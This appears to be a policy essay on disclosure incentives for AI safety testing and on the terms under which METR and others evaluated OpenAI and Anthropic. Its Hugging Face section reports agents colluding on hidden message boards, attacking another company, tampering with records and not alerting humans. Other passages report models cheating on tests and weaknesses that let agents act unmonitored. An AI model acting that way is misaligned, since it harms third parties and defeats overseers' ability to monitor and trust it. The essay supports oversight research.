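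If testing costs money, the result depends on what customers expect. When they expect developers to test, a developer that stays silent gets 20, so it will pay up to 56 for a test that raises its average to 76. When they don't expect testing, a silent developer gets 76, and testing in secret adds only 16.8. At any price between 16.8 and 56, the market can therefore settle into either pattern: developers test and customers expect it, or developers don't test and customers don't expect it. In such a market, a custom of testing before release could achieve much of what a law requiring it would.

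#### Is less testing a loss?

In this example, the developer is better off under the duty because it saves the price of the test. Nobody else loses much, because although the test distinguishes good models from bad ones, the results don't change what customers buy or lead anyone to fix a model. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure can lead sellers to spend too much on information for this sort of reason, and concluded that mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers.

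Safety tests matter because someone can act on the results. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of a flaw, and the developer can repair it for 30, raising the model's value from 20 to 100. Even under the duty, a developer that tests earns 91 on average before paying for the test (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70). That is 15 more than one that doesn't test, so it will test if the price is below 15. If it must also publish the flaw it repaired, and the publicity costs it 50, it loses an average of 15 (0.3 × 50) and no longer has a reason to test. Whether developers keep testing can therefore depend on how harshly the public treats flaws they have found and fixed.

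#### When the costs of testing differ

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) later reached a less stark result than Matthews and Postlewaite did. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, they let the cost of testing vary from firm to firm and assume customers can't see the differences.

In the example, half the developers can test almost for free and the other half can't afford to. Without a duty to publish results, the first half test their models, publish the results for the sound ones (35% of all models), and stay silent about the flawed ones (15%). Customers can't tell these flawed models from untested ones, so they pay about 63 for either, which is more than a flawed model is worth and less than an untested one is worth. The duty would prevent developers from hiding failures, but in this example it also stops all of them from testing.

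Polinsky and Shavell's own version is less extreme. The duty to disclose reduces testing but doesn't end it, because a firm can still profit from knowing its risks by adjusting its price. They conclude that either system can be better for society and found no simple rule for telling which. The voluntary system produces more good news that people can use, while the duty prevents firms from hiding what they know.

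Their footnotes add another qualification that matters a great deal for AI, which is that firms often have a hunch about their own products before testing them. Suppose half the developers have reason to put the chance that their model is sound at 0.9, and the other half put it at 0.5. Under the duty, the confident developers expect 92 from a test, well above the 76 that customers would pay for an untested model, so they test and publish. Customers then realise that the untested models come from the doubtful half and pay only 60 for them. A doubtful developer also expects 60 from a test, so it still has no reason to run one.

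When developers have hunches about their models, they therefore do much of the testing that the duty had discouraged, and silence becomes suspicious again. Unfortunately, the developers who still don't test are the ones who have doubts about their models.

#### What a duty to test would change

If the law requires the test itself, as the EU's rules do, a developer can no longer avoid a bad result by not testing. If the law also requires publication, customers learn whether each model is worth 100 or 20, and the developer loses only the price of the test. Even without a duty to publish, customers would know that a result existed and would assume that an unpublished result was a failure, so developers with good results would publish them.

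Polinsky and Shavell agree that a disclosure duty would not harm testing if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that it can. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to fire but not the toxicity of the smoke. A law requiring only a biological-weapons test would likewise let a developer skip investigating whether its model sabotages safety research. Dranove and Jin add that when the law singles out one aspect of quality, firms may invest in it and cut back on others.

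The developer's choice of test also matters. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market where sellers choose the information they provide. Raising the standard for a pass can make such tests more informative. If developers were required to test but could set the passing standard themselves, the result could be many passes that provide very little information.

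#### Penalties and liability

Tougher enforcement of a publication duty doesn't remove the problem. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) finds that strict enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that when a seller must pay buyers damages for withholding what it knew, higher damages make it disclose less often. The likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product they know little about. That would matter less for AI disasters, because many victims would never have bought anything from the developer.

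Liability for the harm itself has a different effect. If a firm must compensate customers for all harm, however careful it was, customers don't need to worry about the risk, so Polinsky and Shavell find that it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. If customers can also take precautions, the firm has a reason to reveal bad news, because their care reduces the harm it must pay for. If the firm is liable only when it was careless, the results are much the same as with no liability. A developer is unlikely to be able to pay full compensation for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so liability is weakest for the risks that the disclosure laws were written to address.

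### When does it pay to let an evaluator in?

The decision to share raises a different problem, because the developer already has the evidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, consider a developer deciding whether to give an evaluator confidential access to its deployment logs. The evaluator's advice is worth 10 to the developer. If the findings become public, through the evaluator's report or some other route, the developer loses 30. If it refuses access, it gains and loses nothing.

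The developer shares if its gain of 10 is more than its expected loss, which is 30 multiplied by the chance of publication. It therefore shares when that chance is below one in three. Two changes in the terms raise this limit.

| Terms | Advantage of sharing over refusing | Loss if published | Shares if the chance of publication is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 10 | 30 | 1/3 |
| Redaction halves the loss | 10 | 15 | 2/3 |
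| Refusals become public, at a cost of 8 | 18 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Both changes | 18 | 15 | No limit: it shares even if publication is certain |

A developer that refuses publicly loses 8, so it gains 10 and avoids that loss by sharing. With both changes, the developer is 3 better off if it shares, even when it knows that the findings will be published.

Redaction and public refusals affect readers differently, although the table makes them look interchangeable. If the half of the loss that redaction removes comes from trade secrets and attack details, readers give up little. If it comes from embarrassment, the developer has agreed to share because the report no longer contains the bad news. Publicising refusals takes nothing out of the report, but it works only if people notice and if other developers have accepted similar terms, since a refusal doesn't stand out when every company refuses.

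#### A publication rule can make sharing cheaper

The developer should base this decision on how much sharing adds to the chance of publication. Suppose that without a publication law, the findings stay secret if the developer refuses and have a 0.4 chance of coming out if it shares. It would then lose 12 on average by sharing, more than the 10 it would gain, so it would refuse.

Now suppose a law requires developers to publish some of their own findings. The same facts have a 0.5 chance of coming out if the developer turns the evaluator away, and a 0.7 chance if it lets the evaluator in. Publication has become more likely in both cases, but sharing adds only 0.2 to the chance, an expected loss of 6, so the developer lets the evaluator in.

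A rule that applies only to what evaluators find gives a developer a reason to share less, because the developer can avoid the rule by having no evaluators. This suggests that publication requirements discourage confidential sharing least when they cover a fact regardless of who discovered it.

#### Who stops sharing first?

The loss of 30 is an average over good and bad findings. For example, it could reflect a 30% chance of a bad finding that would cause the developer a loss of 100. A more confident developer might put the chance of a bad finding at 10%, which makes its average loss 10, and would share unless publication were certain. A developer that suspects a problem might put it at 60%, and would refuse to share if the chance of publication exceeded one in six.

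If a new rule raises the chance of publication from 0.1 to 0.3, only the worried developer drops out. The number of companies that work with evaluators might hardly change, but evaluators lose access to the one they most needed to see. Counting evaluations before and after a law would not reveal this loss. But once most confident developers share, the public can learn something from a refusal, which is another reason to make refusals known.

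Developers can also look for a more lenient evaluator instead of refusing. Dranove and Jin describe research on credit ratings, where a seller can approach several agencies and publish the most favourable result. The published ratings are then too generous even if every agency is honest. An AI developer could do the same with evaluators whose contracts let the developer decide which results are published.

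### What these arguments leave out

Developers and evaluators deal with each other at every major release, whereas Grossman deliberately assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again. An evaluator that publishes more than it agreed to may lose access to the next model, and other developers will hear about it. Good evaluators may stop working with a developer that treats evaluators badly. Both sides therefore have reason to keep promises that would make no sense to keep in a single encounter. But an evaluator that depends on being invited back may become reluctant to report bad news.

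Publishing repeatedly also changes what a developer reveals. Smith points out that managers forecast bad news more often than the standard theories can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they delay. But Dranove and Jin note that a firm with a good result may hesitate to publish it because it might have to keep publishing when the results get worse. A developer that reports its monitor's miss rate once will face questions if the next system card omits the figure.

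The theories also depend on buyers punishing silence, but most of the people a catastrophe would harm aren't customers. A company that wants a model for programming may pay the same price whether or not the developer has published its biological-weapons tests. The gap between 100 and 20 in the example would then almost disappear, along with the pressure to disclose. Unravelling should work better for programming ability than for the dangers that SB 53 covers, unless regulators, investors or staff press developers to disclose.

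Developers also decide how much to test, not only whether to test. They need many tests just to build a model that works, and publication rules are unlikely to stop those. The rules are more likely to discourage optional work, such as reading another thousand transcripts, following up a strange result, or asking whether last month's incident had happened before.

Publication may also discourage staff from writing things down. Polinsky and Shavell's duty to disclose depends on the state being able to discover what a firm knows by compelling testimony and demanding documents. Staff who expect outsiders to read their messages may raise a worry in a meeting but leave it out of the minutes, or write that a monitor's performance was "mixed" when it missed five cases out of eight. The company's own managers and later evaluators then learn less. The sharing example assumes that the logs and reports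 are worth 10, but they could become less valuable if staff record less in them, even if the developer opens its files to evaluators as readily as before.

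## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see and report?

In real agreements, developers and outside evaluators negotiate how much access the evaluator gets and how much it can publish, whereas in the previous section's examples the developer simply grants or refuses each. They decide which model version and records the evaluator can see, how many days it has, and who can cut material from the report afterwards. METR has often published these terms along with its findings, so its work with OpenAI and Anthropic is a useful record of how they have changed.

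### Early access with no right to publish

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, and tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release. Some people took this for auditing, and METR later wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

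All of the work took place under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would influence the decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, as OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card. ARC tested several early versions but couldn't fine-tune them (train them further for a particular task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which accepted longer inputs and solved some problems better. According to the card, ARC would have to test that version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's riskiest abilities.

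The difference matters because people expect an auditor to speak up about anything alarming. Under these agreements METR couldn't have done so, so the public couldn't conclude anything from its silence.

By 2025 METR was publishing its own reports on OpenAI's models and had more information to work from. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", in which METR asks a developer to confirm the assumptions behind METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Sato, a METR employee, explained in a forum comment that the public GPT-5 report left out some details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that these redactions didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review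 was reasonable for a document not intended as robust, formal oversight.

OpenAI still required METR to get its approval before publishing. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text, and its June 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol has the same note. For the Sol evaluation, METR had the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw written reasoning, and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire, far more than ARC had for GPT-4.

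The communications team's role in the approval is a reason for caution, because that team looks after the company's image, whereas lawyers can check a report for trade secrets. Still, the finding about Sol's record rate of cheating was published, even though OpenAI's communications staff are unlikely to have welcomed it.

### What a reviewer can tell the public about redactions

Under a different arrangement in 2025, Anthropic let METR read both the full text of a risk report and the version meant for the public, and asked it to comment publicly on the difference. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with that conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

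Anthropic also supplied a draft review by one of its internal teams, unredacted samples from its tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 hadn't crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. It allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of Opus 4. Evaluators under separate NDAs normally can't discuss their tests with each other.

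Anthropic asked METR to assess the redactions on four points:

- the general nature and scope of what the company had removed
- whether METR agreed with the publicly stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them were material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed. METR accepted Anthropic's reasons for the redactions, which were to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. It thought publishing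 the passages would have brought little benefit, or even done harm.

Only one group of redactions was material to METR's assessment. It concerned how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic at least summarise this material. The public version then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, along with some details about Opus 4.1. It did not disclose the estimate itself. METR's agreement that the report's conclusion extends to Opus 4.1 therefore rests partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates either, so it had to trust Anthropic on them.

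The private exchange also made the public report more accurate. Anthropic first answered on METR's checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on the subject in another model's system card. METR still can't publish the checklist answers.

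METR had little opportunity to check the other answers. It asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic called for volunteers, but by publication METR had interviewed only one. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Under the NDA, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no modifications. They had an informal understanding that the review was meant to catch leaks of confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR stated that it had not changed any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review.

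An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Much of the drop came from Anthropic fixing the problems, which is a good result. But the public never saw the full list, so it can't tell how sound the report was before METR read it.

### Publishing without the developers' approval

In early 2026, METR obtained stronger terms from four developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered a detailed questionnaire for METR's Frontier Risk Report about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies gave METR nonpublic information and let it publish without their approval. The companies may have accepted these terms more readily because all four faced the same scrutiny.

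The report also drew on METR's first stay at a developer. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, including a bug that left some of the agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

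METR had editorial control over this report, but readers learned less about what was missing from it than they had in 2025. Charnock and colleagues note that the published version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission.

### How an evaluator keeps secrets, and can lose them

Developers are more likely to agree to such terms if they trust the evaluator to keep what it learns confidential. Besides the codenames and restricted access described in the first section, METR limits who may know what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it. Staff label documents and chat channels with their confidentiality level so nobody has to remember it. For each evaluation, METR makes a copy of its analysis code that only the people involved can open.

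Much of the policy concerns conversation. New staff practise on mock questions designed to draw out secrets. The policy warns them about meeting titles that show on room-booking screens, poor soundproofing, and forecasting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. METR logs slips and near misses and reviews them.

METR's staff must also use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Outside official communications, METR asks them to avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no developer has a model close to doing a certain task, because these could reveal what unreleased models can do. The precaution is sensible, but the public loses out because some of the people best placed to correct a misleading claim about a model aren't free to do so.

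Even careful evaluators get attacked. On August 31, 2026, METR published details of the two incidents mentioned in the first section. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using an app with a flaw that exposed it to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key to public models and used it for three weeks, spending about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because its tests routinely use enormous amounts of computing and it wasn't paying for the credits.

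The May incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. After a tip-off, METR found that hackers were systematically probing its public systems, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made it possible to query one of its databases through a public website. The database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

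METR has since moved its public websites onto separate infrastructure and hired a security lead. Before publishing its account, METR showed it to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes in response.

METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either case, but a developer could reasonably conclude that its secrets are safer in its own building. It could still give evaluators access by bringing them on site. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lets a developer show them more, because they can work on company computers under physical security.

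### Six days at OpenAI

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, METR publicly urged independent investigations of such incidents, and OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on one. OpenAI gave access voluntarily, since no incident-reporting law required it. The two sides reached an agreement on July 29, and three investigators started that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days on site over three visits and published on August 26. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

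Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on a shared board. About 700 of them joined an attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

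#### The period and the questions

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI disclosed in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Both subjects were out of scope, so the investigators couldn't check OpenAI's account of them.

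OpenAI told the investigators that it chose June 26 as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and July 13 as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The investigators' own evidence supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside their remit.

The end date also weakened the evidence about the days in scope. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. According to OpenAI's Black Hat talk, by July 19 agents had enough control of the system that they could fairly feasibly delete or edit messages. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the record, but they had no transcripts from those last days to check it against.

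Within the period, the investigators could address seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The first six resemble questions METR had proposed in a public outline for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a fair question, and the answer was partly yes, because an estimated 30 to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This answer also moves some of the responsibility from the models to the design of the test.

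The agreement excluded other questions from METR's outline, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded assessment of how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the full extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

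The investigators could therefore report much about what the agents did but very little about how OpenAI handled them. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. An independent explanation of that delay would have been valuable, but the seven questions did not cover it.

#### Transcripts that arrived late

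OpenAI originally planned a single visit of two days. The evidence available to the investigators grew a good deal after that.

| Visit | Evidence | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries at first; about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries by the end | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but signs that most of the relevant activity was missing |
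| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | A nearly complete chronology, and the discovery that agents had tampered with some of the records |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this search missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

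For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the transcript of every agent that matched a search for use of the main message board. The investigators repeated their test and traced nearly all of the 100 messages to agents in the new set. Some activity was still missing from individual transcripts, but the investigators no longer had to rely on OpenAI's judgement of which agents mattered.

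On August 3 the investigators asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it as long as they could describe the gap clearly. OpenAI accepted, explaining that collecting everything would take substantial additional time. If the investigators had published after the second visit, the report would have lacked one of its main findings, the tampering.

OpenAI read a draft in which the investigators warned that they had probably seen only a minority of the activity. It then checked that estimate, collected the larger set and invited them back. The prospect of publication seems to have made OpenAI share more, because otherwise the public report would have carried a prominent warning about missing evidence. The timing doesn't prove this, since OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way and the company may have needed two more weeks to assemble the data.

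#### What the investigators couldn't examine

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't use. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access either. This looks more like a security measure than an attempt to hide something from outsiders, but it still limited the findings. The investigators could read what the model had done but couldn't run experiments to see what it would do with different instructions or a different task.

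The evaluators also had no direct access to data in OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for what they needed. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so the evaluators reconstructed the times, and OpenAI gave them 20 exact times to check their method against. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

The investigators had too little time to read most of the material themselves, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made errors that they sometimes didn't catch for a while, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators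 saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

Another company's model might have analyzed OpenAI's confidential transcripts more neutrally, but using it would probably have meant sending them to a competitor.

#### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that wasn't already public. It removed some quantities, technical details, and context about how the main model was trained and used.

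OpenAI also limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They left out at least one passage because it wasn't among the 30 and they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it. OpenAI had them remove the absolute numbers from a chart of certain system failures, and they warned readers that they might also have rounded the figures in a way they were deliberately not describing.

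The report opens with a redaction statement, an evaluator's public note on whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. The investigators attest that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text indicates otherwise. This is useful, but those conclusions answered seven agreed questions about a limited period. The statement therefore doesn't rule out the removal of other information that could be very important to the public, such as information about OpenAI's safeguards.

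OpenAI gave other feedback, and the investigators made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. These changes went further than those in the 2025 Anthropic review, in which METR made no changes to tone.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It was 37 pages long, against 91 for the independent report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in it that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. METR and Redwood hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood with the same title as the full independent report, noted that confirming OpenAI's claims was out of scope. Someone who read only OpenAI's report could easily assume that METR and Redwood had checked it.

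### Withholding evidence and softening a report

The limits on dates, questions and models all let a developer withhold evidence from an evaluator. The public can also get an incomplete account when an evaluator has the evidence but softens its report to keep its access.

The public can often find out that a developer withheld something, because an evaluator usually knows what it asked for and didn't get, and can say so if its agreement allows. Readers know about the deactivated model and the excluded weeks because the investigators wrote about them. Softened wording is much harder to detect, because only people who saw the earlier drafts can compare them with the published text, and those people generally work for the evaluator or the developer.

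Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They wrote that they had known their report might give developers a reason not to bring in outside researchers after future incidents, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

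They didn't specify which judgement calls they meant. They could have just chosen a milder adjective, or they could have left out a criticism. They were willing to adjust the report both to protect METR's own access and to avoid discouraging any developer from sharing important information about AI misbehaviour.

That may have been the right choice, since the public might have learned less in the long run if a harsher report had led the next company to refuse. But readers can't tell how much candour the investigators gave up. Readers who know about the pressure also have reason to discount the report's praise for OpenAI, even if that praise was sincere. For example, the report describes OpenAI as very forthcoming, although most of the transcripts arrived only for the third visit. Both can be true, because OpenAI's staff were busy with their own investigation. But outsiders can't know whether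 the first draft described the company the same way.

The main findings show little sign of having been softened. The authors reported that hundreds of a company's agents knowingly joined an attack on another company, and they devoted several pages to the limits of their evidence. The restrictions on scope probably kept more from the public than any softening did, though this is hard to judge because only the restrictions are visible.

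A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that nobody should call it independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact what it didn't like and refuse access next time. The commenter blamed OpenAI, not the authors, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let the team come back twice. A third was glad to have more than the company's own account.

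The report had some independence, contrary to the critic's claim, though the critic describes the terms accurately. The investigators took no fee, tested whether OpenAI's data was complete, and reported that the first large set was incomplete. Their position was weak because they had no right to be there and depended on an invitation. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators employee-like access, which would make the next invitation less uncertain if the contracts guarantee that access.

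Charnock and colleagues note that developers who choose when to hold a review may hold it when they expect good news. OpenAI invited investigators in after very bad news, which counts in its favour. But the attack and OpenAI's part in it were already public, so keeping investigators out wouldn't have kept the incident secret. As in the previous section's sharing example, a developer has less to lose by granting access when the damaging facts are already out. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do after an incident that nobody outside had noticed, when inviting investigators would reveal that something had gone wrong.

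## Who decides what an embedded evaluator may publish?

On September 12, 2026, just over two weeks after METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow AI progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

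The comparison with an employee describes what evaluators may see, but it doesn't settle what they may publish, since employees normally can't publish what they learn at work. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Days later, OpenAI published principles that promised assessors "editorial independence". Under those principles, the developer and the assessor agree on scope and access before testing. The assessor discloses its methods and conflicts of interest and controls its findings, but the developer may still protect sensitive information.

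Under OpenAI's principles, a developer seems to give up the power to approve a report before publication. But it could still remove information, forbid the evaluator to mention the removal, or choose which records and staff the evaluator sees.

On September 29 the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". They promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the one-page document did not explain how the reviews should work.

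### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluation organisations, had already published its own terms. More than 100 people had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) when it appeared on September 18, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. They asked for at least five things:

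- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
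- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should be secure even if they reach such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories accepted redaction, but only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit, which is unusual, would let a developer hide a weakness until it had fixed it, but not permanently. Intellectual property is the ground most open to broad interpretation, as trade secrets are in the state laws.

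The letter points to AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of terms that others could adopt. AEF-1 includes a checklist on the conditions of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, filled in the checklist for OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days before release, but it got four. The standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The completed checklist showed readers how rushed the test had been, though it didn't get SecureBio more time.

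Apollo Research added in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in arose long before a finished model existed, so testing the finished model could not have caught them. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and an outsider can't examine those procedures by sending prompts.

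### The private negotiations

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5, more than three weeks after the promises. One person said Anthropic's position in some of its talks appeared to have changed by October 8.

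The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. One source described two possible precautions. Employees could watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Neither precaution would directly censor a report, but an employee who sits in on the work would hear what staff tell the evaluator, and the ban would make each evaluator more dependent on one company.

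Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

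These replies narrow the dispute but don't refute the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's reply leaves open how much counts as confidential. Reuters had seen a contract between a developer and an evaluator that can bar the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If the developer also decides what is confidential, such a clause gives it much of the power of an approval right.

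On October 22, METR and Redwood described a pilot at OpenAI that had stricter terms than the practice OpenAI had outlined to Reuters. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each group sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring between July 21 and August 11. The researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI computers that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored.

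OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, though they expected more openness in future. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this. Outsiders had little way to judge how serious the problems were.

### Anthropic's terms for METR, and for everyone else

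Anthropic reached an agreement with METR first. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models (the design of their neural networks).

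According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work with other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. Clubic also reports that the six work in isolation from the rest of METR, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

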